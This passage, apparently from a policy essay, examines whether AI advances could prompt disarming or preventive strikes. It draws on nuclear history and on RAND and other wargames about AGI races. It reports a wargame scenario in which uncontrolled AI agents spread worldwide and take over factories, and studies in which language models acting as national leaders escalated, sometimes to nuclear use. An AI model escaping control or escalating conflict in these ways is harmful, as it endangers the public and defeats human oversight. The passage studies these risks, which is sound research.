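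Fearon also thinks the threatened state would have many ways to respond. If a general chose between plans by privately tossing a coin, AI could not predict the choice before the order went out. If submarines became detectable in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea he credits to Andrew Lim. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable. Winter-Levy does not go that far, but he agrees that the attacker would have to get almost everything right.

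Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been nearly impossible, but thinks the main obstacle has been cost. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford large networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A rival whose costs stayed the same could not keep up.

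Pimpale frames the problem as a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If state A can add a nuclear missile for $1 million and state B must pay $10 million for an interceptor, A can overwhelm B's defences cheaply. Pimpale argues that B would have the advantage if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

That example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, whereas a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. If each interceptor still had a 55% chance of hitting, B would also need six to be 99% sure of stopping one warhead. At $100,000 each, those six would cost $600,000, still less than A's missile. But if the missile also released five convincing decoys, B would need 36 interceptors, costing $3.6 million. Cheap decoys could therefore cancel much of B's advantage unless AI could identify them.

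Pimpale's evidence for lower costs comes partly from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale argues that production includes a good deal of office work, and that components are expensive mostly because of research and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But some of the testing is physical, and AI could not eliminate it just by working faster.

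He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to make a disarming strike possible, and that only the United States or China could attempt one. He acknowledges that coordinating the strike would be extremely difficult. Preparation would take months, and a leak would probably lead the target to disperse its forces.

The submarine studies do not fully address Pimpale's argument, because he assumes that one state pulls far ahead, whereas Stefanick expects the great powers' sensor technology to improve roughly in parallel. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the outcome depends on whether AI progress outpaces the rival's ability to adapt. They expect the rival to adapt in time in most cases, partly because cheap countermeasures can be effective, but they accept that a very fast advance could leave it vulnerable for a period. Even then, they say, the leading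 state's armed forces would need time to test the technology and change their procedures. On the published evidence, a complete disarming strike looks unlikely in the next decade, but this is much less certain if the target has fallen far behind in AI and ignored the danger.

### Acting on fear

*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that losing secure retaliatory forces could create dangerous pressure to escalate. Fear of losing them could have much the same effect, and Pimpale expects that fear to influence policy before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors.

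One likely response is to rely more on launch on warning. In 2024 President Putin announced a policy under which Russia might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information about a massive air or space attack crossing its border. A Chinese military document also allows retaliation before enemy warheads land. According to Pimpale, fear of an American first strike was reportedly one reason for China's change of policy.

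Launch on warning leaves leaders very little time. Pimpale estimates that they would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. An intercontinental missile would allow that, but one launched from a nearby submarine could arrive in under 10 minutes. To respond before such a missile landed, a government would have to drastically shorten human review or delegate launch authority beforehand. Pimpale points out that at some point the risk of starting a war by accident exceeds the risk of a disarming strike.

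Winter-Levy describes the same problem in less extreme measures. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash. A submarine that limits radio contact is harder to find, but its government may have more trouble reaching it. Giving junior officers authority to launch protects against a cyberattack on the leadership but makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

A's leaders may also misread what B is doing. Stefanick notes that conventional naval operations in or near a bastion can threaten the missile submarines there, even if nobody intends to start a nuclear war. If A's leaders believed that B's AI could find those submarines, they might take the arrival of a few of B's attack submarines much more seriously. This fits Fearon's concern about mutual fear of a first strike during an intense crisis. He thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, even if B's leaders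 believe their chances of success have improved.

Some advances in AI would be almost invisible to rivals. They would notice a network of sensors across the ocean, which takes years to build, but software that extracts more from data a state already collects could go into service without any outward sign. A might then miss a real danger and fail to protect its forces, or imagine a danger that did not exist, and B would have no easy way to reassure it.

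Pruet and colleagues argue that a state's belief that it has time to respond to an AI advance can itself be stabilising. Convincing reasons to think that submarines will remain hidden may therefore improve stability before any new protection is ready. Exaggerated claims about wonder weapons could be destabilising, and Lalwani advises governments to speak carefully about racing to build them.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

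Much of the thinking about AI and war borrows from nuclear strategy. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that Cold War ideas remain useful if strategists apply them carefully. AI and nuclear weapons differ in several ways that affect how quickly a rival feels it must act.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see and count it? | Largely: satellites can photograph silos, bombers and submarines in port | Partly: data centres are visible, but what their software can do is not |
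| Does it destroy by itself? | Yes | Mostly no: it works through other weapons, sensors and networks |
| Does it spread? | Slowly: nine states have the bomb after eight decades | Quickly: Pimpale puts China about seven months behind the United States |
| Does the advantage wear off? | Slowly: an old warhead can still destroy a city | Often, as rivals copy it or adapt, unless AI speeds up its own improvement |
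| Is there an assured reply? | Yes, with a secure second strike | No equivalent reply in kind |
| Can anyone check a pledge? | To some extent: inspectors can count missiles and launchers | Only with difficulty: military and civilian systems may look alike |

Uncertainty about a rival's AI generally increases the pressure to act quickly. If A's leaders cannot tell what B's AI can do, they may prepare for the worst. Secrecy can also delay a crisis, because A will not react to an advance it has not noticed, but its leaders may have less time to respond once they find out.

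AI's dependence on other equipment reduces the pressure to act quickly. A warhead is dangerous as soon as a state can deliver it, whereas a better submarine-tracking program may need thousands of sensors before it threatens anyone. A rival can watch the state build those sensors and respond. Cyberattack and better analysis of existing data are the exceptions, since neither requires much new hardware.

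Because AI spreads quickly, A can hope to catch up, and B is under pressure to use its lead before losing it. If AI improved itself so quickly that B's lead kept growing, the pressure to act would shift to A.

A is less secure without an assured means of retaliation. A state that loses much of its nuclear force may still be able to destroy the attacker's cities, but one that falls behind in AI cannot count on its surviving AI systems to do comparable damage. Sabotage, on which MAIM relies, may fail, and nuclear threats are poorly suited to deterring small attacks. A therefore has more reason to act before B's lead becomes large.

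Pledges to hold back would ease the pressure if states could verify that others were keeping them. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. These measures might show which systems were military, but not how well those systems could find a submarine.

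A disarming strike would still need physical equipment, and some of it is easier to count than software. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellite networks and missile interceptors as well as the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading state would agree, because it would give up an advantage and its rival would have little to offer in return.

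## The historical record: how states met a rival's advance

Fear of being struck first seems to have rarely caused wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter called a war preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked in the near future. Among nearly 70 interstate wars since 1816, he found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in those three, the attacker had other reasons to fight.

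Reiter thought that leaders hold back partly because striking first makes them look like aggressors. On the morning of 6 October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's chief of staff proposed an air strike on Syria. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she expected to need American help and feared losing it if Israel fired first.

Three of nearly 70 wars were preemptive, or less than 5%, but that is not the chance that a frightened state will attack. Estimating that chance requires knowing how many crises gave leaders strong reason to fear a first strike, and there is no agreed count. Three wars would be an alarming record if there had been only ten such crises since 1816, but a reassuring one if there had been a hundred.

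Wars that begin from fear of long-term decline are more common. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted 29% of major interstate wars as either preemptive or preventive. Such counts depend heavily on how a historian interprets the attacker's motives, since a government that wants territory may also fear decline, and will usually claim self-defence.

Scholars also disagree about whether technology that favours the attacker makes war more likely. Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that it does, and that it contributes to other dangers, including secrecy, arms races and the temptation to use a temporary advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) tested the claim on three and a half centuries of wars and found mixed support.

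### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to AI, because a rival can see a shift in power coming and has to decide whether to stop it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted consideration as serious if, for example, a leader or cabinet minister privately argued for a strike or asked another country to join one.

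Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counted more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. Most happened during ongoing wars. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Some of these attacks had little to do with fear of a bomb. Iraq, for example, hit Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two strikes outside ongoing wars in seventy years, both by Israel.

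Governments have considered attacking more often than they have attacked. Fuhrmann describes at least seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered striking the other's nuclear facilities but did not. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona complex in 1967. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help against a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks that raid might well have started a war.

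States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had previously been in violent conflict with the target, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgments about which cases belong in the data.

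More surprisingly, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation appeared to discourage attacks. Yet Indian officials remembered worrying that the world would condemn them for bombing Kahuta, and American officials remembered thinking that the military consequences of bombing China or North Korea would be too severe. Such worries may have decided particular cases without producing a clear statistical pattern. The finding also applies only to targets without nuclear weapons, so it is no reason to think that governments would ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation.

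### July 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a war that military plans are said to have forced on politicians. Each great power planned to call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had fixed long in advance. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia, which had longer distances to cover and fewer railways, was still assembling its army. The plan became less likely to work with each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not.

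Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia's government first wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but its generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt any later general one. The tsar hesitated, then ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

German plans left almost no time between mobilising and fighting, because troops had to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège in the first days. The German chancellor apparently learned of this only on 31 July. When the Kaiser asked the next day whether the army could leave France alone and turn east against Russia, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

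The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the timetables had trapped the statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg and others have replied that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant and ordered it anyway. The dates give this reply some support. On 5 and 6 July, more than three weeks before Russia mobilised, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary and accepted the risk of war with Russia. Moltke had been calling for an early war since at least 1912, because he expected Russia's growing army and railways to make a later war much harder to win. A German general who had worked on the railway plans also argued after the war that the army could have turned east.

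Germany therefore had a preventive motive, based on how strong it expected Russia to be by 1917, and a preemptive one, based on Russian train movements that week. The timetables probably did not create the willingness to fight, but they ruled out the partial measures that the tsar and the Kaiser sought at the end. They did this through technical decisions that political leaders had barely examined. Software that prepares a military response could narrow a government's choices in the same way if its designers plan only for full-scale war.

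### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only state with the atomic bomb. It could have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets built one, but did not. This period is the closest historical test of Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union preventively in the postwar years, and Prebeck, writing for the US Air Force's university, says the United States considered it. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's public archive, concludes that the idea "never got a serious hearing", most likely because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The two accounts are compatible if officers and commentators discussed preventive war but presidents never came close to ordering it. In August 1950, the navy secretary,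 Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country might start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the remark.

It is hard to tell how far moral objections, rather than military weakness, kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing alone would not bring about a surrender. A monopoly on AGI might give its owner a far better chance of winning, or it might be just as hard to use.

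The American leaders who might have acted to preserve the nuclear monopoly also thought they had more time. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Stalin was in the weaker position and did not attack either. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in overall charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet spies had already supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied the design closely. Meanwhile, Stalin kept a large army in Europe, and his diplomats acted as though the bomb did not impress them. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. He had good reason to expect to catch up, and he was willing to take considerable risks until then.

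### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test changed American policy within months. An American aircraft detected the fallout in early September 1949, and officials began to argue over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The government's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most members thought the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing stock of atomic bombs, so in the terms of the race models, they saw little difference between coming first and second.

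President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. His final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a weapon. When the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman may have been right about the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design its hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have gone ahead with the bomb whatever the Americans did, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity. But Truman did not have Sakharov's evidence. He inferred from the Soviets' ability to build the bomb that they would build it, and a government that knows little about a foreign AI project may reason the same way.

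The United States decided quickly to develop a hydrogen bomb, but the weapon took years because in January 1950 nobody knew how to build one. Calculations showed that Edward Teller's preferred design would not work, and a workable idea came only in early 1951. The first full-scale test, in November 1952, used a device far too heavy to be a weapon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some of the same reactions in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in 1955. Under pressure to have something ready, the US Air Force took delivery of a handful of "emergency" hydrogen bombs in early 1954, before anyone had test-fired their design. The main American response was to race to develop the bomb, and early fielding was a by-product of that race.

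### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, which had no working missile of comparable range. American intelligence analysts soon estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four.

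Several parties had reasons to encourage the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and tended to produce the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could prove that the missiles were not there.

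The United States responded by expanding its nuclear forces, eventually deploying about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. It kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. It also sent Thor and Jupiter missiles to exposed sites in Britain, Italy and Turkey, much like those that Ellsberg had criticised for making both sides readier to strike. The effects on stability varied, because the submarines gave American leaders more time in a crisis but the missiles in Europe gave Soviet leaders less.

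By the time American officials knew that there was no missile gap, their build-up had left the Soviet Union far behind. Historians generally see this as one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect Cuba from invasion. American fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist had thus helped to bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Neither side attacked the other in response to Sputnik, but the reaction to it could still have led to nuclear war.

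### China's first test

Kennedy considered attacking China over its nuclear program more seriously than Truman had considered attacking the Soviet Union over the Soviet program. Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's options included tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland to destroy key plants. In 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev about joint action but got no encouragement.

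Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy, was less alarmed. In September 1964 he and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They did not rule out striking the facilities if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The programme had not become less advanced between the two presidencies, so the change came at least partly from the president. Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* uses case studies of American presidents and Israeli prime ministers to argue that leaders' beliefs help explain preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. If she is right, the same report about a rival's AI might lead one president to order an attack and the next to ignore it.

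In 1964 the United States refrained from attacking China's nuclear program, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Officials feared a large conventional war in Asia, and some of their analysts thought a small Chinese arsenal would change less than Kennedy had expected. American officials had similar fears in 1994, when they considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis for a few years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

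In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet and Chinese forces fought along their border. Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. China had only a small arsenal and few means of delivering it. The Soviet Union did not strike the facilities, and the two governments opened border talks that autumn. China's arsenal may have helped deter an attack, but so may the prospect of a long war with the world's most populous country.

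### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel attacked much more readily. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Both programmes had a single critical facility, neither country was close to having a bomb, and both had fought Israel in several wars.

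Both reactors were also unfinished. Israeli planners wanted to hit Osirak before Iraq loaded it with fuel, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material towards Baghdad. A deadline like this can lead a government to attack a project years before it becomes dangerous. Israel attacked Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection. A data centre that serves mostly civilian customers might be no safer if a rival believed it would soon be used to train a decisive military system.

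Analysts still disagree about whether the 1981 raid worked. It destroyed the reactor, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But a 2004 policy brief by Reiter found that the attack did not substantially delay the Iraqi programme and may have hastened it, according to a summary quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and give other countries a false sense of security. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some Iraqi facilities because the United States did not know about them.

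In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and bombing seemed unlikely to work against a programme spread over many sites. That forecast held until 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan.

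The conditions behind the forecast had changed by then. Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024, which gave them the history of direct violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps considered important. Air strikes had weakened Iran's defences, and its allies in Lebanon and Syria had lost much of their power to hit back. The second reason for doubt, that a dispersed programme is hard to destroy, did not prevent the attack but did leave its result uncertain. American estimates of how long the attack had delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

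The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The Washington Institute had warned that a preventive attack would probably be the first round of a long campaign of air strikes, covert action and economic pressure. If the target can rebuild, the attacker must be willing to attack again, and the burden of prevention keeps growing.

### Who raced and who attacked

| Advance | Alarmed state | Main response | Did the other side have nuclear weapons? |
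|---|---|---|---|
| Russian rearmament and mobilisation, 1914 | Germany | Attacked within days of the mobilisation | None existed |
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | Soviet Union | Raced, and tested a bomb in four years | Yes |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | United States | Raced for the hydrogen bomb | Yes, a few |
| Sputnik, 1957 | United States | Built missiles and put bombers on alert | Yes |
| Chinese bomb, 1964 | United States | Considered an attack, then accepted the test | Not before the test |
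| Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Israel | Attacked | No |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israel | Attacked | No |
| Iranian enrichment, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Attacked | No |

Since 1945, states have usually answered a major rival's advance by building weapons of their own. When they have deliberately attacked nuclear programmes, they have mostly targeted countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is partly true by definition, because such attacks are normally meant to stop a country from getting its first bomb. Cases in which a government considered attacking a state that already had one are more informative. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered striking China in 1969, but both governments held back.

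Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack. Egypt and Syria invaded Israeli-held territory in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, and Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona during the Gulf War. Egypt and Syria had limited aims. Iraq was already at war with a far stronger coalition, and its missiles landed well away from the target. Sabotage may be more common than the record suggests, since successful sabotage leaves little evidence. If the United States or China decided to damage the other's AI programme, the history of air raids might be a poor guide to what the attacker would try first.

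This evidence comes from very few cases. Suppose historians agreed on ten occasions when a nuclear-armed state made a threatening advance and its rival did not attack. If the chance of an attack were 10% each time, all ten would still pass without one about 35% of the time, and if it were 25%, about 6% of the time. The record can therefore rule out the claim that breakthroughs usually lead to war between nuclear powers, but it cannot show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

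Luck may also make the past look safer than it was. Bennett's study of the risks of nuclear use lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. Governments also keep many of their deliberations secret, so leaders may have considered other attacks that are not yet publicly known. Some states may never have started a weapons programme because they expected it to provoke an attack, and these counts do not include them.

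AI differs from these earlier technologies in speed and visibility. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the atomic bomb even with stolen plans, and Iran's enrichment programme had been public knowledge for more than two decades before it was bombed. Those intervals left time for meetings, consultations with allies and changes of president. If an AI project went from interesting to decisive in a few months, its rivals would have far less time for the second thoughts that stopped the proposed raids on Kahuta and on China.

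Earlier advances also produced evidence that both sides could recognise. A filter on an aircraft confirmed the Soviet bomb within days, and satellite photographs eventually showed that the missile gap did not exist. Even so, American intelligence took about four years to correct its overestimate of Soviet missiles, which were large and stood on fixed launch pads. A mistake about a rival's software could easily last longer, and until it was corrected, the government that made it might be building weapons, deploying them or making threats because of it.

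## Crisis games with officials, experts and language models

Researchers can study how officials would react to a rival's AI breakthrough by running a game in which officials respond to one. Armies and think tanks have long used such games to rehearse crises. The players discuss AI itself, so their arguments bear on the question more directly than Truman's did, but they also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

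RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The standard version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior American officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. In each turn, the players hear a briefing, discuss what it means and recommend a response.

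### A Chinese programme and an American claim

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

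Either claim could be wrong, since the Chinese timetable may be too optimistic and a company seeking public money has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The players realized they had to judge these technical claims before they could decide much else. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. In a post about the series, Girven notes that even experienced policymakers struggled with technical and geopolitical uncertainty at the same time.

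Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but damage stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, through measures ranging from export controls to sabotage. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

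The race model of Abraham and colleagues helps explain how a group like this could read the same intelligence report, agree about everything China was doing, and still disagree about how to respond. In their example, accelerating gains a country 12 before the shared danger is counted, so a player who puts that danger at 5 would favour accelerating and one who puts it at 20 would hold back. A player who puts the danger at 5 would also hold back if they expected rivals to copy AGI quickly, because coming first would then bring only a third of the advantage and accelerating would gain only 4.

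Many of the measures the players discussed would have helped their side in an AI race. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures are less dangerous than bombing a data centre, but they could alarm China if it believed it was already behind.

Some of the urgency came from the exercise itself. Its designers chose the 12-month timetable, and the players had two hours for both turns. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers recorded 43 hours of meetings. A real committee facing a year-long Chinese programme would meet many times, give its analysts questions to answer and perhaps change its mind.

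It is also unclear whether belief in a first-mover advantage made players more aggressive. People who already favoured a hard line towards China may have found the advantage easier to believe in. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling half the groups that rivals would copy AGI within six months and the other half that the lead would last for decades. If groups given the second briefing consistently chose riskier options, the belief would be the cause of their aggression.

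### Responding before knowing who attacked

In another RAND exercise, players must respond to an attack without knowing who carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack disrupts autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. One week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

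Before that news arrived, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

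A group that blamed China at once could therefore have spent the week preparing to fight the country whose help it turned out to need. If the players thought China was 60% likely to be responsible and expected to learn the truth within a week, mobilising immediately would carry a 40% chance of targeting an innocent country. It would be better than waiting only if a week's delay against a guilty China did more than two-thirds as much harm as mobilising against an innocent one.

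Fear of another attack makes that week look riskier. Players in all four runs said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This is close to Schelling's argument that the fear of being struck can be a reason to strike. But the players also suggested steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These steps would give the United States more time without threatening anyone.

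Not knowing who is responsible for an attack can also slow a government's response. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In their scenario, China exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. If real governments have the same trouble, a state that sabotages a rival's data centres might go unpunished for weeks. That would make immediate escalation less likely but sabotage more tempting.

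Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the Robot Insurgency exercise's four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. RAND first invited people whose government offices had dealt significantly with AI policy, then widened the search. These players probably take AGI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would. If Rendall and colleagues are right that inexperienced officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a real cabinet might at first be slower to act than these groups.

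Elected politicians have begun to take part in these games too. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where members of Congress had to weigh responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, the players represent one country and the designers write the other side's moves. The exercises can show which options Americans would consider and what information they would ask for, but not whether China would back down, retaliate or misunderstand, because no one plays China. RAND plans to compare more runs before drawing conclusions about which policies work best, so for now the exercises are better for identifying problems than for measuring how often groups choose a dangerous course.

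### Rivals at the same table

Intelligence Rising, a strategic simulation game described by Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025), typically has four competing teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version but find the board game's results more instructive.

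Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years found that cyber operations were widespread, especially for espionage. They also found that cooperation was hard to achieve and that governments were often still dealing with the effects of one generation of AI when the next arrived. Widespread spying might make an attack less likely, if Karl Mueller is right that China might prefer to copy an American AGI.

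The facilitators relied partly on memory, and a game's rules can produce the patterns people later find in it. If the rules make theft easy and diplomacy slow, teams will steal more and negotiate less, even if they would act differently in government. Running the game with several sets of rules would show which patterns persist when the rules change.

Breakwater, a newer RAND game, deals directly with preventive attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions behind it, including under what conditions competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks. RAND published the first results as initial observations and hypotheses, which seems appropriate for early plays of a new game.

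A game like this, if run enough times, could test Burdette and Demelash's view that the state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than its rivals. Researchers could give some players a lead that was about to disappear and others a rival that was about to pull ahead, then compare how often each group attacked. They could also make the change take six months in some games and ten years in others. If players attacked as often in the slow version, the argument that gradual shifts leave time for bargaining would look weaker.

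In August 2026, CNAS (2026) urged American policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials might learn that most of their options would fail, which could discourage a reckless attempt. But if Chinese leaders heard about the exercise, they might take it as evidence that the United States was considering an attack.

### Language models as national leaders

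It takes months to gather enough senior officials for a handful of games, whereas language models can play hundreds without that delay. This makes the models useful for research on crises if they behave like leaders, or if governments intend to use similar models.

In an early study of this kind, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which language models controlled eight fictional countries, choosing each day from a list of diplomatic, economic and military actions. All five models tested tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict. The countries built up their arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

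Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reproduce meaningful differences between opponents with different characteristics. A simulation with this flaw will miss much of what matters in a crisis, because a cautious general and a reckless one act differently.

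Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison with human experts is still a reason for caution, because a game played only by models cannot show whether people would have done the same.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

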